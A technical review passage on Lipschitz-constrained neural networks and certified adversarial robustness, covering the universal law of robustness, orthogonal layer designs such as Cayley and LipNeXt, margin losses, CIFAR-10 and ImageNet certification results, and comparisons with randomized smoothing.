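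To be robust at a radius of 0.4, the classifier must give the same answer when the new coordinate is 0, so it has to reproduce the arbitrary assignment from the corners alone. The number of points that ReLU networks of a given size can label in every possible way grows only polynomially with the number of weights. For some assignments, the network therefore needs a number of weights exponential in n, although an accurate classifier without the robustness requirement needs only one weight.

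Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result of this kind in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. On some tasks with well-separated classes, even ones that a flat boundary can separate, a ReLU network's robust error on new data stays above a fixed level unless the network's size is exponential in the input dimension. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension, the required size is exponential in that dimension instead. A moderately large network is enough to fit a given training set robustly. These lower bounds on size apply to the worst tasks, which are built from arbitrary patterns, and a real task may be regular enough to need a smaller network. The OR function, for instance, needs only a single neuron that computes a maximum.

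Even when a small enough network exists, training may not find it. Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on artificial problems where the best solution is a cone, which scores exactly 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51, MaxMin networks 0.87 and networks that sort the whole layer 1.00. With 512 inputs, the scores were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00. MaxMin and full sorting can represent the same functions if depth is unlimited, so approximation theorems do not distinguish them.

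Proving that such a network exists also does not guarantee that it works on inputs outside the training set. Huster and colleagues expected their construction, which places a separate cone around every example, to generalise poorly. It certifies half the separation on every training image, but its score is 0 for any new image at least c/2 from all of them, so it cannot classify that image.

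## Theorems on learning from finite and noisy data

A network that can represent the target function still has to learn it from examples, and some examples usually have wrong labels. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for every input between 0 and 1, but each label is randomly 1 or −1 instead. If two inputs 0.01 apart have the labels 1 and −1, a model that fits both must have a slope of at least 200 somewhere between them, although the task constant is 0.

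When the dimension d is large, points drawn at random from the unit sphere are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, unless their number is exponential in d. Huster and colleagues' construction, which puts a separate cone around each example, can then fit any labels of 1 and −1 with a Lipschitz constant of 2, but storing the positions and heights of n cones takes n(d + 1) parameters. A model with fewer parameters generally needs a larger Lipschitz constant.

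### The universal law of robustness

How much steeper is the subject of a theorem that Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It has four main assumptions:

- The inputs are isoperimetric. This means that at a random input, any bounded L-Lipschitz function differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)), where c is a fixed number. Gaussian inputs scaled to a length of about 1 have c = 1. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify if there are not too many components.
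- The labels are noisy. Their average variance around the correct answer f*(x), written σ², is above 0.
- The model has p parameters of limited size, and a small change in the parameters changes its outputs only slightly.
- The model's mean squared error on the n training examples is at most σ² − ε, so it has fitted some of the noise.

With high probability, every such model then has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

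(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The factor ε/σ reflects the size of the overfit. If the model fits every label exactly, then ε = σ² and the factor is σ. For labels of 1 and −1, σ is 1 if they are coin flips and about 0.2 if a random 1% of them are wrong.

A Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore requires about nd parameters when the noise is substantial, whereas about n are usually enough to fit n labels if smoothness doesn't matter. Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the formula is close to the best possible. With fewer than nd parameters, projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions and placing one cone per example there gives a constant of order √(nd/p).

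### Why smooth functions rarely fit noise

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before the data are drawn. Suppose the labels are coin flips and f is an L-Lipschitz function with outputs between −1 and 1. If the mean of f is 0 or less, f can equal 1 only at inputs where it is at least 1 above its mean, and isoperimetry makes such inputs rare. If the mean is positive, the value −1 is rare for the same reason. For Gaussian inputs with d = 3,072 and L = 10, the probability that f takes the rare value at a random input is at most 2·exp(−15.36), which is less than one in two million. To fit 50,000 examples exactly, f has to take that value at about 25,000 of them, which has probability at most about 10^(−159,000).

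A larger family of functions has more chances to contain a 10-Lipschitz function that fits the data. If a network has p parameters and each can take 1,000 values, there are 10^(3p) possible networks, so the probability that at least one of them is 10-Lipschitz and fits is at most 10^(3p − 159,000). This probability is negligible for networks with fewer than about 53,000 parameters. For L = 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 5.6 million parameters. Dividing L by 10 multiplies the required number of parameters by roughly 100, which is consistent with L scaling as √(nd/p).

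Real parameters can take any value in a range, so Bubeck and Sellke cover the range with a fine grid and use the fact that nearby parameters give nearly the same function. Their argument also covers approximate fits because a model's error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise. For example, when f* is 0 and the labels y are 1 or −1, the mean squared error is 1 − 2·(average of y·f) + (average of f²), so an error of 1 − ε requires the average of y·f to be at least ε/2.

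### How large is the bound?

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 pixel values each. For a network with p parameters, √(nd/p) is then about 12 at p = 10⁶, 4 at p = 10⁷ and 1 at p = 1.5·10⁸. Only the trend is meaningful. Using a hundred times as many parameters reduces the bound tenfold, and using four times as many examples doubles it.

The values depend heavily on the omitted factors. For an exact fit to coin flips with a million parameters of 1,000 values each, the counting argument gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of about 2.4 instead of 12. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) derives a version for approximate fits with explicit constants, including a factor of ε/512, which he did not try to optimize. For a million parameters and Gaussian inputs, his lower bound is at most 0.012. For the bound to hold with 95% probability on 50,000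 examples, the training error must also be at least 0.69 below the noise level, which is at most 1.

All these values assume inputs of length about 1. An image with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 55, and multiplying the inputs by 55 divides the bound by 55.

The law can still limit the robustness ratio L*/L. If f* is constant and the labels are noisy, the task constant is 0 and any model that fits the noise has a positive constant, so its ratio is 0 however many parameters it has. If the task constant is 1 and the noise forces the model's constant to be at least 4, the ratio is at most 1/4. More data lowers this limit if the model has the same number of parameters and keeps fitting the noise. If the law's lower bound on the model's constant is below the task constant, it places no useful limit on the ratio.

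### Which assumptions matter

The counting argument fails if parameters can be arbitrarily large, because a single number with enough digits can encode any amount of data. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network in which one adjustable parameter selects among 2^(2^d) functions. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most on the order of d^1.5. Even when the number of labels grows exponentially with d, with high probability some setting of the parameter fits at least three quarters of them.

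This trick does not work for networks with one hidden layer and a piecewise linear activation such as ReLU. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that fitting n noisy labels with m hidden neurons requires a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the size of the weights. Such a network has p ≈ md parameters, so this is the same rate as √(nd/p). The proof uses the kinks where neurons switch on. Two neurons with huge weights can cancel only if their kinks lie on the same hyperplane, and then one can merge them. At any other kink, the slope jumps by the full weight of one neuron. The slope of an L-Lipschitz function can jump by at most 2L, so a large weight there forces L to be large. Shmalo's argument does not extend directly to smooth activations.

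The isoperimetry assumption is harder to defend for real images. Wu, Huang and Zhang showed in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) that without this assumption the bound weakens from √(nd/p) to √(n/p), which is only 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and a million parameters. Peter proved the original rate under a milder condition on the inputs, but only for models with fewer than about 16 parameters per example, and showed that some such limit is unavoidable. The limit excludes the very large models that could fit noise smoothly in high dimensions. Independence of the examples matters less, since Peter obtained the same rate for inputs that form a Markov chain, in which each depends on the previous one.

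Because classifier scores have an arbitrary scale, *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It considers finite families of classifiers in which even the best member has some error on new data, and takes p to be the logarithm of the family's size. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the best member's error on new data, its average distance to the boundary is at most of the order of √(p/(nd)), provided that p is at least n and some regularity conditions hold. This bound is about 1/√d when p is close to n, and p must be about nd for the distance not to shrink as d grows. Certified radii cannot exceed the distance to the boundary, so the bound also limits the robustness ratio for labels.

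### Tests on trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They kept only networks that reached at least 99% training accuracy within 400 epochs, which excluded one. The average distance to the boundary, which they estimated with attacks, grew with width and then levelled off. Attacks can miss the nearest boundary point and so overestimate this distance. But on CIFAR-10 the average margin divided by a Lipschitz bound from the ECLipsE method, which does not depend on attacks, also grew. The fully connected networks were only about 50% accurate on new CIFAR-10 images, so the experiment shows little about good classifiers.

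Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks of up to 64 widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the labels randomized, and measured their slopes at the training inputs. The typical slope rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit all the labels, then fell. The product bound followed the same pattern. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found a similar rise and fall in the largest slope at the training inputs, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In a two-dimensional example, this lower bound was 136. A dense search of the whole region gave 144, and the product bound was 389.

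The pattern agrees with the law. Small networks cannot fit the noise, so the law does not apply to them, and beyond the threshold extra parameters allow a smoother fit. But the pattern is weak evidence for the formula, because neither group tested whether the Lipschitz constant falls as 1/√p. Khromov and Singh also saw the rise and fall with unshuffled labels, so added noise is not the only cause. A network that fits noise with a smaller Lipschitz constant than the bound allows would refute the law, but with Peter's constants the bound is too low for this to be a serious test.

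Bubeck and Sellke made a rougher comparison, which they called highly speculative. In experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters if digit images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. The ImageNet estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. They assumed a dimension of about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, or roughly 2,000, but they also cite an estimate of 40. With 40, nd is only 560 million, and existing networks would have been large enough.

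Size alone does not guarantee robustness either. Peter's review cites Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random-feature models, in which training changes only the last layer. At every size, these models stayed sensitive to input changes.

### Leaving the noise unfitted

The law applies only to models that fit the noise, and a model doesn't have to. For example, if the correct answer is always 0, the model that always answers 0 has an error of σ² and a Lipschitz constant of 0. Bubeck and Sellke say that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law's conclusion, and they cite experiments from 2020 in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks.

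Khromov and Singh's results also support this reply. They trained networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. At a given width, the Lipschitz constant rose with the share of shuffled labels as long as the network could fit them. Once it no longer could, the constant fell, presumably because a network that cannot memorize random labels does best by giving almost the same output everywhere. Wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did. In a separate experiment on a small artificial dataset, the largest measured slope grew 63-fold during training at width 256 and 40-fold at width 65,536. Some of this growth is needed to learn the task, so stopping training too early would also reduce accuracy.

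Noise is hard to recognize in practice. If two inputs 0.1 apart have the labels 0 and 1, one label could be wrong, or the task could have a slope of 10. A limit on the model's Lipschitz constant would resolve this ambiguity if the task's constant were known, but noisy labels make the task's constant hard to estimate too.

A low limit on the Lipschitz constant does not always prevent overfitting. On the high-dimensional sphere, a constant of 2 is enough to fit labels chosen by coin flips. More, Das and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences in *Does Order Matter*. If an L-Lipschitz model has a mean squared training error of e, an attacker who can change each input by up to ρ can raise that error to at most (√e + Lρ)². With e = 0.25, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is 0.36. But if the noise level is 1, the model's error on new data is at least 1 even without an attack. Such a model seems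 accurate and robust on its training data only because it has memorized the labels. A limit on the constant prevents this only if the examples are close enough together.

### How many examples a Lipschitz function needs

If all we know about the target function is that it is L-Lipschitz on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the number of examples needed to learn it to within η at every input grows like (L/η)^d. This is because the cube can be divided into about (L/(2η))^d cells with sides of 2η/L, and in each cell the target may have a cone of slope L that reaches either η or −η at the centre. The sign in each cell is independent of the signs in the others. If a cell contains no examples, the model's answer at its centre is off by at least η for one of the two signs, so every cell needs an example.

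For L = 1, η = 0.1 and d = 10, (L/η)^d is 10¹⁰, or ten billion. The cone argument proves that the learner needs at least 5¹⁰ examples, about ten million, even if the labels are perfect and it can choose the inputs. A regular grid of about 10¹² examples is enough when distances are Euclidean, because every input is then within 0.1 of an example. More and colleagues found the same kind of growth in the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every L-Lipschitz function with outputs between −1 and 1 to within η. This logarithm is at most a constant times ((1 + LD)/η)^d, where D is the diameter of the region and the constant depends only on d.

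Real inputs may lie near a surface of lower dimension, in which case the exponent d is the surface's dimension. If that dimension is three, (L/η)^d falls from ten billion to a thousand. But Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates slightly above 10 for the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, and its training set has only 60,000 images, so low dimension probably does not explain why networks can learn to read digits. The task must have more structure than a Lipschitz condition describes.

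Fitting noise also requires a larger Lipschitz constant when the data have a low intrinsic dimension d. Among n inputs in a bounded region, some are only about n^(−1/d) apart, so fitting noisy labels requires a constant of order n^(1/d), no matter how many parameters the model has. More and colleagues showed that the order is the same for error measured under attack. For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions, 3 in ten dimensions and 37 in three.

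A learner also needs fewer examples if it only has to be accurate on average. The reduction can be extreme when the inputs are isoperimetric. For Gaussian inputs of length about 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a 1-Lipschitz function is within 0.1 of its mean on all but about one input in two million, so a learner needs little more than an estimate of the mean. For the target to vary substantially across inputs, it must be much steeper or the inputs must come from several separate clusters.

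Average smoothness helps in a similar way when the target is steep in only a few places. For example, a function on the three-dimensional unit cube might be 0 on one side, 1 on the other, and rise between them with slope 100 across a layer 0.01 thick. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, but its average slope is 1. A learner could divide the cube into equal cells and copy the label at the centre of each. A grid designed for the constant of 100 uses 500 cells per side, or 125 million examples, to keep the error within 0.1 everywhere. Keeping the average error within 0.1 takes only 12 cells per side, or 1,728 examples, because the errors occur only near the thin layer. Probabilistic Lipschitzness applies the same idea to classification by limiting how many inputs lie close to inputs with a different label.

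However, a small average slope does not certify robustness. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy labels while its mean squared slope is exponentially small, because in high dimensions narrow spikes around the examples take up almost no volume. A tiny change to a training example could still alter the function's answer.

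## Training experiments with bounded networks

A certificate requires a limit on the network's slope everywhere, and that limit must still hold after gradient descent has changed the weights thousands of times. A designer can enforce it by adding a penalty to the loss, by computing the weights with a formula that keeps the spectral norm at or below 1, or by choosing updates that preserve the norm. Most current designs use one of these methods to get orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal matrix (WᵀW = I) is a rotation or a reflection, and all its singular values are 1.

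### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

Even if every spectral norm is at most 1, the product bound can be loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 1. Ten such pairs have a Lipschitz constant of about 0.001, but the product bound is 1, so a certified radius computed from the bound is about a thousand times too small.

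Orthogonal layers avoid this, as in Kuang and colleagues' result on linear layers, because they leave all distances unchanged. The activation must also preserve slopes, as MaxMin and the absolute value do. The output of such a network before its last few layers changes at a rate of exactly 1 in every direction, so the product bound for that part is exact.

### A penalty in the loss

Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. For every weight matrix W, they added the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, using the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Four such steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999.

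Each training step on the classification loss moves the weight matrices away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few correcting steps before the next one, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal but not exactly orthogonal. If each of 32 layers has a spectral norm 1% too high, the network's Lipschitz constant can be as large as 1.37, and certificates that assume a constant of 1 could be 37% too large. The penalty helps training, but a valid bound must still be calculated afterwards.

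### Formulas that always give a valid layer

Trockman and Kolter (2021) built orthogonal layers with the Cayley transform. It starts with a square matrix θ of free parameters and forms A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The layer's weights are

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. If it did not, some nonzero vector v would satisfy Av = −v, so vᵀAv would be −‖v‖², but vᵀAv is 0 for every skew-symmetric matrix. W is also always orthogonal, because

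WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

where the last step swaps the two middle factors.

In two dimensions, A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), and the formula gives a matrix with rows (1 − a², 2a) and (−2a, 1 − a²), all divided by 1 + a². For a = 0.5, the rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), a rotation by 53 degrees. Every value of a gives a rotation, so ordinary gradient descent can change a without breaking the constraint.

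The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. In two dimensions, it gives a rotation by a radians. Several later designs use other formulas:

- Prach and Lampert's AOL (2022) divides each column of θ by the square root of a sum, which adds up the absolute values in the matching row of θᵀθ. This needs no matrix inverse and keeps the spectral norm at most 1, but the result is only roughly orthogonal. If θ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the singular values become 1 and 0.41.
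- SLL, which Araujo and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same sums inside the ReLU layer with a skip connection that Meunier and colleagues had proposed. The sums replace the spectral norm in that layer, so no power iteration is needed.
- Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer (2023) puts the activation between two matrices and takes both from a single, extended Cayley transform.
- BRO, by Lai and colleagues (2025), uses the reflection I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. It reverses all directions that the columns of θ span and leaves the perpendicular ones alone. If θ has few columns, the matrix to invert is small.

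All these formulas add computation to every training step, especially for convolutions. The Cayley and BRO designs first apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and then apply a second transform to get back to the image.

### Updates that stay orthogonal

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal weight matrices and changes them only by multiplying them by other orthogonal matrices. Each update removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, uses the rest to form a small skew-symmetric matrix S, and replaces the weights W with W·exp(S).

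Exact matrix exponentials take a lot of computation, but for small S the first few terms of the series are enough. In two dimensions, I + A + A²/2 stretches vectors by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4), which is 12% too much when a = 1. Hu and colleagues use these three terms only if the Frobenius norm of S is below 0.05, which keeps the error to at most 0.00002% per update in any dimension. They add one or two terms for larger updates. Once per epoch (one pass through the training data), they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

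This method works on matrices and has no known equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It mixes neighbouring parts of the image by moving some of the numbers stored at each position one step up, down, left or right. Each shift has an orthogonal matrix before it and another after it, so different layers can move different combinations of numbers.

If an image is at least about twice as wide as the kernel and its edges wrap around, a convolution that treats each channel separately preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift with a possible change of sign, so allowing only shifts rules out only the sign changes. Averaging two neighbouring pixels, for example, does not preserve distances, because it turns a pattern of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros. Smaller images allow other kernels, such as the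 weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 on a ring of three pixels. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt was 62.2% accurate without shifts and 85.0% accurate with a quarter of the values shifted. Shifting all of them reduced accuracy to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

### Losses that widen the margins

A certificate at ℓ2 radius ε requires a margin of √2·L·ε. For L = 1 and the common benchmark radius ε = 36/255 (about 0.141), the required margin is about 0.2.

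Networks normally train with cross-entropy loss. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes and a margin M, this is log(1 + e^(−M)). Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training makes the task harder by subtracting √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before calculating the loss. If √2·L·ε is 0.2, an image with a margin of 0.3 counts as if its margin were 0.1, and one with a margin of 0.15 counts as misclassified.

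GloRo, a method from Leino and colleagues' work on global constants, adds an extra class that means "uncertain". The uncertain class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. Suppose √2·L·ε is 0.2. If the top two scores are 0.3 and 0, the uncertain class scores 0.2 and loses, so the answer has a certificate. If they are 0.15 and 0, the uncertain class wins and the answer has no certificate. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, therefore penalises correct answers that lack a certificate.

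Two later losses change which margins training widens most. EMMA, which Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) developed for their network LiResNet, adjusts the required margin for each image according to which class is the runner-up, so that training concentrates on the closest competing class. Lai and colleagues trained their network BRONet with logit annealing, which reduces the reward for widening a margin that is already large. This leaves more of the network's capacity for images that do not yet have a certificate.

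### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant

Many losses also divide the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. Dividing a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by τ changes their Lipschitz constant to 1/τ, so choosing a training temperature amounts to choosing a Lipschitz constant. Rescaling a trained network does not change its certified radii, but the scale used during training affects which function the network learns.

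In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training ResNet-18 networks with fixed Lipschitz constants on CIFAR-10. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack methods. The last column of the table gives the margin required for a certificate at radius 36/255.

| Constant L | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Correct under attack at 0.5 | Required margin |
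|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 0.8 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 6.4 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 25.6 |

The smallest Lipschitz constant does not give the best certificates. With L = 1, even a margin of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of only 57% in a two-class task. The loss stays high for nearly every image, so training keeps pushing to widen margins that are already sufficient instead of improving results on the difficult images. With L = 128, a two-class margin of 6.4 reduces the loss to 0.002, so training no longer pushes the margin toward the required 25.6. This network is less fragile than its certificates suggest, since almost a third of the images withstood attacks at more than three times the certified distance.

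Chiron and colleagues use calibration to choose the constant automatically. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. After each epoch, LiST finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on held-out images and divides the constant by T. This lowers the constant if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the constant always ended near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

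With 1,000 training images instead of 50,000, the process settled at 5.2, although the task was the same. This makes it hard to accept Chiron and colleagues' description of the constant as an intrinsic property of the task and architecture. The value is also a poor choice for certification. They report a certified accuracy of 34.5% in one comparison and 25.8% in another, both below the 62.1% for L = 4. When they also required a wider margin during training, certified accuracy rose to 63.1% and ordinary accuracy fell to 76.9%. Calibration thus selects a reasonable scale for probabilities but does not measure how steep the target function is.

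Bounded networks are still less accurate under attack than adversarially trained ones. In the same study, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which has no robustness certificate, correctly classified 61.9% of images under attack at radius 0.5, compared with 53.0% for the best version of LiST.

### LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

LipNeXt, from January 2026, combines orthogonal updates with shifts, the EMMA loss and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of its inputs. The next table compares it with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. None of them used extra training images.

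| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, narrow | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
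| LipNeXt, wide | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

In five years, certified accuracy at the smallest radius rose by about 12 percentage points. But the ranking depends on the radius. AOL is still the best at 108/255, though its ordinary accuracy is much lower, and the wide LipNeXt does worse than the narrow one at both larger radii. These radii are also small. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each of its 3,072 values by 0.0025, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

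ImageNet had been the main weakness of Lipschitz networks. A LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters labels 57.0% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255. For radius 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network of the same size, which has 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The best earlier certified accuracy at radius 1 in their comparison was 14.2%, from a LiResNet with 51 million parameters.

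The older network is about forty times smaller, so an unknown part of this gain comes from size. At 36/255, BRONet reached 37.6% with 86 million parameters, and 40.7% when it also trained on artificially generated images. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which used no generated images, is only half a point above the second figure. Its more important advantage may be that it trains efficiently at this size. An epoch for the 1-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes on eight H100 processors, against 10.5 for BRONet. LipNeXt also trains in low-precision arithmetic, although its certificates then depend on how well the rounding errors are controlled.

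Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects certified accuracy on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, at radius 1. They kept the network at 32 layers and widened it from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers per position in four steps, each of which roughly doubled the number of parameters. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%. Each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. But at the average rate of 1.8 points per doubling, going from 30% to 50% would take about 11 more doublings, to about 2 trillion parameters, if the trend continued that far.

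Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, networks with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 layers reached certified accuracies of 22.4%, 24.7%, 26.2%, 26.9% and 26.8%. In a separate comparison of networks with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best. That comparison also includes a network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048, but its certified accuracy there is 28.9% instead of 26.8%. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is larger than the gain from doubling the parameters, so it is uncertain exactly where extra depth stops helping.

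These results agree in direction with Bubeck and Sellke's law, under which larger networks can fit noisy data more smoothly, but they don't test its formula. All LipNeXt networks have the same Lipschitz constant by design, and their certified accuracy depends on both how well they classify and their margins.

### What generated images add

On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt further without adding data improved its ordinary accuracy but reduced its certified accuracy. The network fitted the margins of the training images too closely, a problem known as robust overfitting. The usual remedy is to add images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

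Training with generated images raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 3.2 points, so the extra data helped most at larger radii. A network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. Chiron and colleagues' unconstrained ResNet-18 had about the same ordinary accuracy, although it was much smaller and was trained without generated images.

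Extra data also made the choice of layer less important. Hu and colleagues list results for seven other layer designs trained with generated images, including Cayley, SLL and BRO, and all seven score between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. The 2021 Cayley network reached only 61.4%, so better architectures, losses and data together seem to have mattered much more than the formula for the weights.

Brau and colleagues summarise three other studies of generated data. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, gained up to 8 points of certified accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues (2024) found that certified accuracy kept rising as they added generated images. Prach and Lampert (2025) found that, on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points. At that rate, gaining 20 points would take 16 times as many images, and gaining 40 would take 256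 times as many. The trend must end, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% and people also make mistakes on altered images.

### Comparison with randomized smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading methods for certifying robustness to ℓ2 changes. On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images. In 2019, Cohen's team had already certified 37% of images at radius 1, while the Lipschitz network LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022) used pretrained networks, including a diffusion model that removes the added noise before the image is classified, and certified 71% at radius 0.5. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at the smaller radius of 0.14.

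The guarantees from randomized smoothing hold only with high probability, and the sampling is so slow that most studies have tested it on at most 1,000 images, as Hu and colleagues point out. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from approximating how noise spreads through the network instead of relying on samples alone.

The speed of Lipschitz certificates matters most when a network gives many answers at once. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained Lipschitz networks for this task and bounded the number of pixels whose predicted class an attack could change. With a constant of 1, an input change of length ε changes the whole list of scores by at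 most ε in ℓ2. Changing the class of a pixel with certified radius r contributes at least r² to the square of that score change, which cannot exceed ε². Adding up the values of r² from the smallest radius upward until the next would push the sum past ε² therefore gives the maximum number of pixels that can change class. If every pixel has a radius of 0.01, an input change of length 0.2 can change the class of at most 400 pixels in a street scene with a million.

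Massena and colleagues certify a 1,024 × 1,024 image in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than comparable smoothing methods in their own test. They cite a more elaborate smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds per image. A car that must react immediately can use only the fast certificate, even if it covers smaller changes to the image.

### Why attention has no global constant

Most language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and stores a list of numbers for each. Its attention layers update each token by taking a weighted average over all tokens. To get the weights, a layer multiplies the tokens' lists by learned matrices, calculates the dot product between the token being updated and every other token, and applies softmax to the results.

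The input therefore affects both the numbers being averaged and their weights. Take three tokens with the values 0, s and −s, and leave out the learned matrices. If the first token changes from 0 to a small number q, its dot products with the other two become qs and −qs, so the average shifts towards s. The output changes by about

q · (1 + 2s²)/3.

For s = 10 the slope is 67, and for s = 100 it is 6,667. Since s can be as large as we like, no single constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

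If the tokens have a limited size, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is finite. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a theorem that this constant can still grow with the square root of the number of tokens. A text 100 times longer would then have a bound ten times larger. Layer normalisation divides each token by the spread of its own numbers, so its slope can grow without bound as the spread approaches zero. A skip connection x + g(x) can also double the bound at every layer, even if g has a constant of 1.

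Kim and colleagues (2021) proved that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. Their version is Lipschitz, but its bound grows with sequence length. LipsFormer (2023) instead uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two tokens, and also changes the normalisation and skip connections.

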